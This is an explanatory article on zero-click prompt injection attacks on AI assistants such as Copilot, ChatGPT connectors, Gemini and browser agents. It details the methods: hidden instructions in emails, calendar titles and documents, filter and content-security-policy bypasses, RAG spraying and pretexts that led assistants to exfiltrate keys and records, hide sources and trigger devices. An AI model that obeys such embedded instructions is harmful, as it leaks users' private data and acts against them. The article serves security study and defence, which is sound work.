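# Zero-click prompt injection attacks on AI assistants

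## What makes an attack on an AI assistant zero-click

A zero-click prompt injection attack takes over an AI assistant through text that an attacker has put where the assistant will read it, such as an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation. The victim does not have to click or approve anything. Prompt injection uses text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. Security researchers call it indirect when the text is in content the assistant reads rather than in what the user typed. The aim is often exfiltration, which means moving private data to where the attacker can read it. Some attacks instead make the assistant do things its user never asked for, such as deleting appointments.

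The attacks depend on access that companies have given their assistants on purpose. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can read the emails and files its user can open. Google's Gemini reads Gmail and Google Calendar. OpenAI's ChatGPT reaches Google Drive and similar services through connectors, which let an assistant search or use another service.

### How an assistant answers a question about mail

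A language model is trained before anyone uses it, so its training text does not include a user's recent email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the usual remedy, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When the user asks a question, the assistant's software searches a store of documents, here the mailbox, for matching passages. It adds the best matches to the model's context, which is all the text the model has when it writes an answer, including the user's question and the developer's standing instructions. The search selects passages by their relevance to the question, so the context can contain a stranger's email next to an internal budget.

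Some requests call for an action as well as an answer. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) studies Gemini assistants in which a central model breaks the request into tasks and passes each one to a smaller agent for mail, calendar or home appliances. The agent has tools, such as one that lists the week's meetings. Its output, including any meeting title that an outsider wrote, then enters the central model's context.

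Nothing in this arrangement firmly separates text to read from instructions to obey. According to Microsoft (2025), the software joins outside text to the user's request and gives the model both as one input. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from all the text so far. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions when it does this. A command inside an email can therefore shift the model's predictions just as a command from the user can.

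In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which text that someone types into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separate input. David C therefore considers the comparison dangerous, because it leads engineers to expect a cure that may never come. Willison agrees with him about the cause. Discussing a 2025 attack on Copilot in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) writes that models cannot take the source of a token into account once everything has been joined together.

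*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first account of indirect prompt injection. Until then, most work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could leave instructions on a web page for a search to retrieve, or email them to someone whose assistant processes mail. They tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, using pages with instructions in comments that a reader would not see, and on mock assistants of their own. One mock assistant could read mail, look up addresses and send messages. An incoming email made it forward the attacker's text to the user's contacts, whose assistants might then do the same.

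The paper also reported that Bing Chat followed some instructions on a web page that its filters would have blocked if a user had typed them into the chat window. These were demonstrations and did not measure how often such attacks succeed. The mock assistants worked on prepared content and could not reach real systems. Even so, the paper described the attack on email assistants when companies had only begun to release them.

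### A worked example

Suppose Anna buys steel for a manufacturer. On Monday a colleague emails her the company's price limit for next year's contract, 412,000 euros. On Wednesday someone posing as a supplier sends her an email that she never opens. It contains an ordinary delivery schedule followed by a paragraph in white text on a white background. The paragraph contains instructions for Anna's AI assistant to find the price limit in her other mail and end its answer with an image whose web address includes that number.

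On Friday she asks her assistant to summarize the week's mail. The search returns both messages, and the software adds their text to the context. The model receives the characters without their color, so the white lettering doesn't hide them. The model writes a usable summary and adds the image at the end, using an address that ends in 412000.

So far the number has only moved from one part of Anna's account to another. It leaves her account when the chat page displays the answer. Assistants commonly write in Markdown, a shorthand for formatting, which the chat page converts into HTML, the language of web pages. HTML contains the addresses of pictures, and the browser requests each picture from the server at its address as soon as it displays the page. The request includes the whole address, so the attacker, who runs the server, can read 412000 in its log. Anna may see a tiny picture or a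 broken one.

This way of sending data out is about as old as assistants that search the web. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes it in Microsoft's 2023 chatbot. Text on a web page could make the chatbot write such an image, and the browser connected to the image's address automatically. An ordinary link in the answer could carry the same number, but Microsoft notes that the data would leave only if Anna clicked the link.

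### What a content security policy stops

The company that runs the chat page can prevent the request with a content security policy (CSP), a list of the sites from which a browser may load the page's images and other content. The reference site MDN describes the rule for images on its *CSP* page. The guide *Content Security Policy (CSP)* gives an example of a strict policy, in which a page allows content only from its own address and the browser refuses to load a logo from another address under the same domain name. If Anna's chat page had a policy that did not list the attacker's server, her browser would not send the request, and the number would stay in the chat window.

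The policy doesn't stop the hidden paragraph from reaching the model or the model from writing the image. The browser also checks only whether an address is on the list, not what data the address carries. If a permitted site will fetch another address on request, an attacker can ask for an image from the permitted site and have that site pass the number on, because the browser's policy doesn't control what the site's servers do. Large companies tend to permit many of their own services, so this gap matters in practice, and attackers could have used it against Copilot in both 2025 and 2026.

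### The lethal trifecta

By Willison's "lethal trifecta" test, an assistant is open to this kind of theft if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Anna's assistant meets all three conditions.

Without access to internal mail, the assistant could not put the contract ceiling in the image's address. The request would still go out, but it would contain little worth stealing. Anna would also lose much of her reason for having the assistant, since Willison says that reaching private data is one of the most common purposes of tools.

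If the company kept outside mail away from the assistant, the false supplier's paragraph would never enter the context, but Anna's summary would also leave out her real suppliers. Some risk would also remain inside the company. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, which describes an attack on ChatGPT's connectors, points out that a malicious employee could plant instructions in documents that colleagues already trust.

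Blocking the route by which data leaves keeps the number in Anna's chat window, even though the model has followed the attacker's instruction. Willison lists more than a dozen products with this kind of flaw and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking that route. Blocking every route is hard, because an assistant that can use tools has other ways to send data out. Microsoft mentions tools that can write to a public place, as well as covert channels, in which the attacker learns a single bit from whether the assistant calls a tool.

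The test covers only data theft. An assistant that passes because it can't send data out can still give Anna a false summary, as Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat do with search results, or use its tools to damage her calendar.

### Three uses of "zero-click"

Anna clicked nothing, but she did ask for a summary. Researchers also use the term "zero-click" for attacks that require less or more action from the victim.

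The term "zero-click" fits most literally when an agent starts work automatically when a message arrives. A company might set up an agent to answer customers' emails, as firms do with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. An attacker's email would then set off the attack at any hour, without any user being involved. Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, an overview of several such attacks, explains "0click" as "no user interaction", which is exactly true in this case.

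Anna's own case is different, because the email has no effect until a routine request brings it into the context. EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Copilot, worked this way. The security firm Aim Labs, which found it, said the attack did not rely "on specific user behavior", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral state the remaining assumption, which is that the victim will "at least occasionally" ask Copilot for something during normal work. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, also used "zero-click" for three further attacks on Copilot in December 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains that Copilot retrieves the malicious email when the user makes a legitimate request.

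The label "zero-click" is hardest to defend when the victim gives the assistant the poisoned file. Zenity Labs called its attack on ChatGPT's connectors "0-click", yet by its own account the victim uploads a stranger's document and asks for a summary. No further click is needed after the upload. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* instead reported that sharing the document with the victim was enough, without any action by the victim. Zenity Labs' description is the better source for what its demonstration required.

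### One click, and the argument over the label

In a one-click attack, the victim must follow a link. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes one against Copilot's search page for businesses. The page accepted a search query in its web address and passed it to the model, which treated the query as instructions. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a link and send it by email or chat. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters for suspicious links were unlikely to stop it. When the victim clicked, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into the address of an image.

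From there SearchLeak worked like Anna's case, except that it had to get past two safeguards. Microsoft's software turned HTML in the answer into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser requested the image earlier, while the answer was still appearing. The page's content security policy blocked unknown sites but allowed Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search would fetch a picture from any address, so its servers sent the email's title to the attacker.

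Requiring a click can lower a flaw's official severity rating. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale, but The Next Web reported a score of 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, a common scale for the severity of software flaws, and attributed that score partly to the click. A required click also gives careful users a chance to avoid the attack. Varonis advises them to inspect links before clicking, but that would not have helped Anna, who could have protected herself only by no longer asking about her mail.

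An attack can also require a click at the end, to send the data out. Reddy and Gujral describe one version of EchoLeak that put the stolen data in a link for the victim to click, and another that used an image and needed no click. In both versions, the instruction arrived in the same email.

Nassi and colleagues call their calendar attacks on Gemini "1/2-click". The attacks take effect when the victim asks Gemini about meetings or emails. They write that this could count as one click, since the victim has to do something, or as zero, since the average user checks meetings or emails several times a day.

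By their own scoring, the choice seems to make little difference to the danger. They estimate likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3. One score is for user interaction: 3 for none, 2 for a frequent request and 1 for an unusual one. Attacks that wait for an everyday question average 2.5, and the highest category, "very likely", starts at 2.4. If these attacks needed no interaction, the average would rise to about 2.7 and the category would stay the same. If they needed an unusual request, the average would fall to about 2.3, which is only "likely". By that measure, the case for calling a poisoned file zero-click depends on how often people upload documents from strangers. Zenity Labs says that everyone does so daily, but offers no figures.

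## How private data leaves without a click: EchoLeak, ChatGPT Connectors and ReLeak

EchoLeak let a stranger steal data from a company's Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email to an employee. Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Itay Ravia's account for Aim Labs (2025) describes the attack in the order the group built it, including attempts that fell short. Reddy and Gujral later drew on it for a case study.

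The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, and Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The catalog entry, in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), also gives a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores reflect an attack that is easy and needs nothing from the user. Microsoft's is higher because the company judged that the damage could spread beyond Copilot and that an attacker might alter some data as well as read it.

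### The safeguards EchoLeak got past

Only employees can type instructions into a company's Copilot, but an outsider can send email for Copilot to find. Microsoft's XPIA classifier was meant to stop emails containing prompt injection from reaching the model. Aim Labs got past this filter by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the employee, without mentioning Copilot or AI. According to Reddy and Gujral, the filter would have flagged an email that addressed Copilot by name and told it to ignore its previous instructions. But business email is full of requests to the reader, and a filter that blocked them all would block a good deal of ordinary mail. Aim Labs adds that developers have too few good examples of real attacks to train such a classifier properly.

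The next safeguard was meant to remove links to outside websites from Copilot's answer before the employee could click them. Microsoft's filter removed links written in Markdown's usual style, where the address comes right after the link's text, but missed the less common "reference" style. In that style, the text has a label and the address appears elsewhere in the answer beside the same label. Aim Labs' email made Copilot write a reference-style link with private data at the end of its address, and the link stayed in the answer.

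That version still needed a click, so Aim Labs switched from a link to an image. Copilot also removed external images, but its filter missed those written in reference-style Markdown, as it had with links. The content security policy then blocked the attack because the attacker's server was not on its list of allowed servers.

The list had dozens of entries, mostly Microsoft's own services. Aim Labs searched them for one that would fetch an outside address on request. It first found a SharePoint service, but the victim would have had to connect to SharePoint and accept an invitation to the attacker's site. It then found a Microsoft Teams service that required no invitation. The browser asked Teams for an image, which the policy allowed. Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the private data, and the attacker could read the data in the server's log.

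Willison describes the Teams address as an open redirect, which sends the browser on to another site, but Aim Labs reports that Microsoft's server made the second request itself, outside the browser's control. The policy had worked as written, and the mistake was to permit a service that would contact any server on someone else's behalf.

Copilot also cites its sources, which could have led a suspicious employee to the email. In the email, the attackers asked the "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the cited sources. Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken image.

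### RAG spraying

The attack works only if Copilot's search retrieves the email. An attacker could guess what the employee will ask about and write the email on that subject, but Aim Labs considered this too unreliable. Its alternative, "RAG spraying", spreads the malicious text over many subjects so that some part will match whatever the employee asks.

The idea comes from a common way of searching by meaning. Software called an embedder turns each passage into a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions. It does the same with the user's question, and the search returns the passages closest to the question. A short email has one position, so only questions near that position will retrieve it. To match more questions, an attacker can send many emails on different subjects, or one long email that the software will split into chunks, each with its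 own position. Aim Labs wrote one long email with sections headed as guides to onboarding, human resources questions and leaves of absence, and repeated the instructions under each heading.

The group had also considered a subtler method. Swapping letters for similar-looking symbols, or adding random characters, might move a passage to a different position while leaving it readable to the language model. Aim Labs tested this on one of OpenAI's embedders using cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers *a* and *b*:

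similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Two lists that point in the same direction score 1. A text and its altered copy scored as low as 0.7, lower than the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" scored against each other. But the group couldn't use this against Copilot without knowing which embedder Microsoft used. It didn't know that, and it wasn't sure that Copilot searched this way at all.

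The plain version with headings was enough for the demonstration. Aim Labs reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but gives no success rate, so we can't tell from its account how long an attacker would typically have had to wait.

### A new kind of flaw, or an old one?

Aim Labs called the central weakness an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information from the documents and earlier messages in the context, so the attacker didn't need to know what was there. Anything in the context was at risk, including the chat history, files Copilot had retrieved and the names of the user and the organization.

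Aim Labs compares this to a known problem in computer security, in which a program with few permissions gets a more privileged program to open files for it. The sender of an outside email has no permission to read internal documents, but Copilot does, and the email used Copilot's access. The group argues that a specific name helps engineers build a specific defense. For example, programmers had long used the term "buffer overflow" for data spilling past the memory set aside for it, but a protection called the stack canary came from studying one variety, the stack overflow.

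Willison thinks the pattern has the same cause as every other prompt injection, so it is not new and doesn't need its own term. He is right about the cause, and Aim Labs itself classifies EchoLeak as indirect prompt injection. The term could still be useful if it leads to a workable check, such as one that detects when an outsider's email causes the assistant to draw on internal files. Aim Labs says it has built guardrails of this kind, but it had a commercial interest in presenting the threat as one that existing products didn't cover.

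Sources also disagree about whether EchoLeak was the first of its kind. Aim Labs calls it "the first known zero-click AI vulnerability" and the first practical attack on a language model application that criminals could use. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in real use. But Willison calls it "an extended variant" of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products.

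Aim Labs makes a narrower, better-supported claim in the same account, that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to the malicious content or let the attacker take only very limited data. With EchoLeak, the email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot found it, and the attacker could then take anything in the context. That was an advance, but it doesn't show that the earlier demonstrations were impractical. The image method was already two years old. Nobody has reported an attacker using EchoLeak, so "weaponized" describes what it could have done.

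### From the report in January to the fix in May

Microsoft took almost five months to fix the flaw. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that the company had a fix ready in April but delayed it after its engineers found further vulnerabilities in May. The catalog entry, which shows that Microsoft reserved the flaw's number on April 9, is consistent with this account. The company finished the repair on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public on June 11, 2025.

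Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, thought the wait was on the "very high side" for a flaw like this. heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* suggests it took so long because the flaw was of an unfamiliar type and Microsoft needed time to find and brief the right teams.

Microsoft said that no customer was affected, according to Aim Security's page of questions about EchoLeak. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw three days after the disclosure. These statements are about actual theft, and many companies had still been exposed to the flaw. Aim's two accounts differ on whether those companies could have protected themselves. In the longer account, Aim says that, to the best of its knowledge, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack. On the page of questions, Aim blames Copilot's default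 settings and says companies could configure Copilot to ignore outside email. That setting should have kept EchoLeak's email out of Copilot's context.

### AgentFlayer and ChatGPT's connectors

In August 2025, researchers showed that OpenAI's ChatGPT had a similar weakness. Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security firm Zenity presented AgentFlayer, a group of attacks on several companies' assistants, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. The attack on ChatGPT's connectors, covered in BGR's *Security Researchers Just Hacked ChatGPT Using A Single 'Poisoned' Document*, began with a document that the victim uploaded.

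The document contained instructions in white letters one pixel high. Zenity Labs designed them to steal API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to online services, from the demonstration victim's Google Drive. Keys suit this kind of theft because they are valuable and short enough to fit in a web address. The hidden text began with a false end-of-document marker, so that what followed would look like a separate message. That message claimed that the request for a summary had been a mistake and that the writer was a developer with a deadline who urgently needed the keys from the Drive. Zenity Labs added this story because ChatGPT tends to resist requests for sensitive information.

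ChatGPT searched the Drive, found the keys and put them in the address of an image. The first attempt failed because OpenAI had anticipated this route. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's page sent the address to an OpenAI service that checked whether it was safe. The service rejected the researchers' address, which pointed to an ordinary testing site they were using to receive the data.

They then moved the image to Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's service for storing customers' files, and OpenAI's check let it through. Azure customers can get a log of every request for their stored files, including any data added to the end of the address. The researchers owned the storage account, so the victim's keys appeared in their log. The check had accepted Azure as a reputable host without verifying who controlled the storage account or whether the image's address contained someone's keys.

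Zenity Labs demonstrated the theft from Google Drive and warned that other connected services, such as GitHub and SharePoint, were open to the same method. Its post gives no date for its report to OpenAI or for OpenAI's fix. *ZombieAgent*, by Radware, another security firm, reports that OpenAI strengthened its guardrails to stop ChatGPT from adding private data to an attacker's link, the method AgentFlayer used. Radware then found new vulnerabilities through which data could still leave ChatGPT.

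### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, a year and a half after EchoLeak, the team that had found it published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft's Copilot under the name ReLeak. The team now works as Cato AI Labs because the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. Simonovich wrote the announcement.

Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that all three attacks begin with an email and that Microsoft's protections against prompt injection stopped none of them. Luca Colantuoni (2026) explains on the Italian site Punto Informatico that Copilot refused blunt commands but followed instructions that looked like legitimate requests. A similar trick had worked in 2025. The attacks differ in how the data gets out.

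The first, CVE-2026-124115, again used an image. Copilot put private data in the image's address, the victim's browser loaded the image through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and Bing's servers passed the data to the attacker. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), points out that SearchLeak had used a similar channel, although it needed a click. Varonis had described SearchLeak publicly by late June 2026. Bing was also on the list of permitted image sites that Aim Labs printed in its account of EchoLeak.

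In the second attack, CVE-2026-124132, the email made Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with private data in its address. Microsoft's systems requested the link when they processed the new file in the background, as they do for files in OneDrive and SharePoint. According to Antipov, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended in the researchers' tests. The employee didn't have to open the document, and closing the chat would not have stopped the request.

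The third flaw, CVE-2026-78501, involved Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python code for tasks such as calculations. The code runs inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach. Microsoft said in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but the researchers found a way around the restriction, and their code sent private data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and gave it 8.6 out of 10, after an initial score of 7.4. Agents that companies build with Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but Antipov says nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

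The researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analyzed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. This automation could make such flaws easier for both researchers and criminals to find.

Cato reported the three flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026. Faisal and Antipov both list the repair dates as September 17 for the code interpreter, November 11 for the saved files and November 15 for the Bing images. The first repair took between four and seven weeks, and the other two took roughly three months or a little more. Microsoft made all three repairs faster than it had repaired EchoLeak, again on its own servers.

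When Cato published its findings, it knew of no real attacks or affected customers. Two of the three catalog entries were still empty, so the public had no official severity scores for the Bing and saved-file flaws. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. The company sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in this criticism, but three working attacks on the same product support it.

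### Which services carried the data out

| Exit | What made the first request | How the data reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak: image through Teams | The victim's browser | A Teams service requested the attacker's address |
| AgentFlayer: image on Azure | The victim's browser | Azure recorded the request in the attacker's log |
| ReLeak: image through Bing | The victim's browser | Bing requested the attacker's address |
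| ReLeak: link in a saved file | Microsoft's file processing | The same processing requested the attacker's address |
| ReLeak: code interpreter | Code in Copilot's sandbox | The code contacted the attacker's server directly |

In three of the five cases, the data left through a trusted Microsoft service. Teams and Bing forwarded it to the attacker's server at the browser's request. Microsoft could have blocked both routes by removing those services from the list of permitted image sites or by preventing them from fetching arbitrary addresses. Restricting what a service can fetch would not have stopped AgentFlayer, because the attacker was an Azure customer and could read the data there without Azure forwarding it.

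The file-processing service was also Microsoft's own, but it worked without the victim's browser, so the chat page's content security policy didn't apply to it. The policy didn't apply to the code interpreter either, which was the only route that didn't need a trusted service to pass on or receive the data. Even a policy that blocked every outside image would have left both routes open.

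## How injected instructions make assistants act: Copilot Studio, Gemini and browser agents

If an attacker's instructions reach an assistant that can send email, the assistant can email data directly to the attacker, without using an image or a link to carry it out. Zenity Labs tested this in early 2025 on an agent made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building AI agents without writing code.

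### An agent that any email could start

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. The agent monitored a mailbox for customers' requests. It looked up each customer's earlier work with the firm, chose a consultant and emailed that person the details, without an employee being involved. Zenity Labs built a simplified copy with a file matching customers to their representatives, a tool for reading customer records in Salesforce, and a tool for sending email.

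The mailbox had to accept mail from strangers because customers wrote to it, and every message started the agent. The researchers' first email made the agent reply with the name of its file. A second, almost identical email made it list its tools, including one that Copilot Studio uses internally for searching. With those names, the researchers could write precise instructions. According to a follow-up by Zenity Labs, one more email retrieved the whole file (about ten rows), and another made the agent fetch customer records from Salesforce and send dozens of them to the attacker's address.

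The trigger started the agent whenever an email arrived, regardless of the sender, and the email tool could send to any address, including the attacker's. Zenity Labs advises builders to specify which addresses can trigger an agent, but this is hard for a mailbox meant for new customers. Limiting outgoing mail to the company's own staff would have been easier, since this agent never needed to write to anyone else.

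Zenity claimed more in its press release than the test showed. It said that the agent Microsoft had presented on stage leaked "entire CRM databases" (customer records). The researchers had attacked their own copy of the agent, and its reply contained only as many records as fit in one email, although an attacker could have asked again. Zenity also counted over 3,000 Copilot Studio agents on the internet that could reveal their tools, which is a count of exposed agents rather than of thefts. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) still called Zenity's report "sobering reading", even though its writer distrusts security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped.

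Zenity Labs reported the flaw on February 21, 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, paid the researchers $8,000 and issued a fix on April 24, after which their attack emails stopped working. Microsoft didn't explain what it had changed, but Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier that filters out prompt injection before the agent reads it. The researchers expect other wordings to get through. A related flaw turned up within a year. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that text typed into a SharePoint form could make Copilot email customer data to an attacker. Microsoft has patched that flaw too.

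### Salesforce's Einstein and the code editor Cursor

Salesforce's assistant, Einstein, had a safeguard that the Copilot Studio agent lacked. When Einstein fetched records, ordinary software displayed them, and the language model didn't read them at that point. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* describes how the model still read them as soon as the user asked a follow-up question, because the records stayed in the conversation.

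An outsider could plant a record through a company's public support form or support email address, because Salesforce can automatically turn these messages into cases. A case's subject line holds only 255 characters, so the researchers split their instructions across four cases. Einstein displayed only the first three records it found, which could keep the planted ones out of sight. When an employee asked for the open cases and then asked what the first one was about, Einstein overwrote the customers' contact details. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, the new email addresses were at the attacker's domain and encoded the old ones, so the attacker could tell who each message was meant for. Einstein can change records only if the company has added an action for it, which the researchers assumed many companies would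 do.

Cursor is a code editor with an AI assistant, and developers can connect it to Jira, where companies track their work as tickets. Some companies turn customers' emails into tickets, so a stranger can again write what the assistant will read. Zenity Labs planted a ticket that asked for access keys, and Cursor refused. When the ticket called the keys by a harmless name, Cursor found a secret in the project's files and passed it on.

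In a second test, Cursor found dummy cloud credentials elsewhere on the computer, even though the researcher had turned on a setting meant to protect files outside the project. It then prepared to send them but needed approval, because the researcher had turned off auto-run, which lets Cursor use its tools without asking. The attack also starts only when a developer asks for help with the ticket, so Zenity's "0click" label depends on how people use the editor.

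Accounts of how the vendors responded differ. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* reported Zenity's statement that OpenAI and Microsoft had patched their flaws and the other vendors had marked theirs "won't fix". Cursor's developers had called the Jira attack "a known issue" and advised users to connect only trusted sources. But Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the Einstein flaw on July 11, 2025. Google said that new defenses had fixed the type of attack Zenity used on Gemini, which had made the assistant give out an attacker's bank account in place of a customer's. Zenity's post on Einstein says the attack "still works", but the post is undated and may have been written before the fix.

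### A calendar invitation that opens the windows

Nassi and colleagues extended this kind of attack to the victim's home. They tested Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. In most of the attacks, the attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Email subject lines and the names of shared files could also carry the instructions.

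The attacker had to know the victim's email address, and the invitation had to appear in the calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The researchers believe the default is to add invitations from everyone, and they expect most people to keep it. The stricter settings would stop a stranger, but the researchers note that a spouse, boss or former friend may already count as a known sender.

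When the victim asked about the week's events, Gemini's calendar agent fetched the planted event title along with the others. Google had tried to limit what a hijacked agent could do by letting only the central model start other agents and by keeping each agent's working context private. But the central model needed the calendar agent's output to answer the question, and that output included the planted instructions.

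Many of the titles contained instructions for Gemini to do nothing until the user typed a polite reply such as "thanks". When the victim saw an ordinary list of meetings and thanked the assistant, the central model started the Google Home agent, which opened the windows. The latest message was harmless by then, and the instruction that made it a trigger was further back in the conversation. The blog Embrace The Red had earlier described this method as delayed tool invocation, and Zenity Labs credits it as the inspiration for the attack on Einstein.

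The researchers sort 14 scenarios into five classes. Short-term context poisoning affects one conversation, as when a title made Google Assistant read abuse aloud. Long-term memory poisoning tampers with the information Gemini saves about its user, so it affects later conversations too. In tool misuse, the agent that fetched the planted text also does the damage, as when the calendar agent deleted a meeting. Automatic agent invocation brings in a different agent, such as the one that controls the home.

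In automatic app invocation, which worked only on Android, Gemini opens another app on the victim's phone. Opening a web page gave the attacker the phone's IP address and therefore its rough location. Opening a Zoom link put the victim on video in the attacker's meeting, and either a calendar invitation or an email could trigger this. To steal meeting titles from the victim's calendar, the researchers sent two invitations. One made Gemini write a URL containing six titles, and the other made it open that URL when the victim said thanks. The researchers used instructions in an email's subject line to steal the subjects of other emails in much the same way.

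| Class | Scenario | Risk | Risk with the proposed defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive content | High | Low |
| | Spam | Medium | Very low |
| | Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Low | Very low |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding meetings | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows | Critical | Medium |
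| | Switching on the boiler | High | Low |
| | Switching lights on or off | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| | Locating the user | High | Low |
| | Streaming video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| | Stealing meeting titles | Very high | Medium |
| | Stealing email subjects | Critical | Medium |
| | A worm that emails itself to contacts | Critical | Medium |

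The paper refers to demonstrating all 14 attacks, but it describes new demonstrations of only 11. The other three are phishing, disinformation and a worm. The claim that phishing would work is an inference from Gemini showing a link to an investment page. The evidence for disinformation is an earlier attack by someone else, and the paper describes the worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft.

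### How the study scored risk

The method comes from a cybersecurity standard for cars, ISO/SAE 21434. It combines the impact of an attack with its likelihood. Impact is the worst of four ratings, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Opening the windows is easy to undo, but its impact rating is critical because someone could then photograph the user at home. Likelihood is based on six scores, which cover the attacker's equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge of the target and preparation time, and the interaction needed from the user.

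As an illustration, take an attacker with a laptop and little knowledge of computers who can strike at any time. The attacker needs the victim's email address, prepares in less than a day and waits for a routine question:

likelihood = (3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 ≈ 2.67

That is "very likely", and an attack that needed no interaction would stay in the same band, at about 2.83. The paper's usual figure is lower because it assumes the attacker needs the skills of a computing graduate.

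The researchers conclude that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but they list only 10 of 14 scenarios in that range, or 71%. The published figure matches 11 of 15, the count if video streaming by invitation and by email are separate entries. The ratings are the researchers' judgments and don't measure how often an attack succeeds.

Their estimate of the remaining risk is more fragile. They assume that Google adopts a set of defenses they propose, including a confirmation step when the assistant acts after reading outside content. An attacker would then need a cluster of specialized processors, doctoral-level skill, inside knowledge of the defenses and months of preparation. The scores become 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, which average 1.17. That falls within the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2, and lowers every scenario to medium or below. But one more point on any factor would raise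 the average to 1.33, and on their grid all six medium scenarios would be high again. If attackers can automate the search for working instructions, as the ReLeak team later did against Copilot, the assumption about months of expert work looks doubtful.

The estimate also doesn't cover the different defenses that Google deployed after the researchers reported their findings in February 2025. In a statement in the paper, Google thanks the researchers but calls the techniques "theoretical", although they had filmed the attacks working on Google's products.

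### Browser agents in 2026

An AI agent in a web browser can act on every site where its user is logged in. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code from one site from reading or acting on another, so an attacker's page can't read the email open in the next tab. But an agent works across all the tabs as the user, so it can read that email.

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs presented attacks on five browser agents under the name PleaseFix. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* lists them as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Microsoft Edge.

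The researchers considered Atlas the best defended. In Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, the user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. An attacker's comment under the post sends Atlas to the attacker's site, where instructions make it open WhatsApp and send a phishing message to all the user's contacts. Atlas had four safeguards: checks for malicious pages, for prompt injection, and for whether the user really meant to act on a sensitive site, and a standing instruction to ask before sending a message. Each depended on a model's judgment of text, and the researchers could rewrite the text until it passed.

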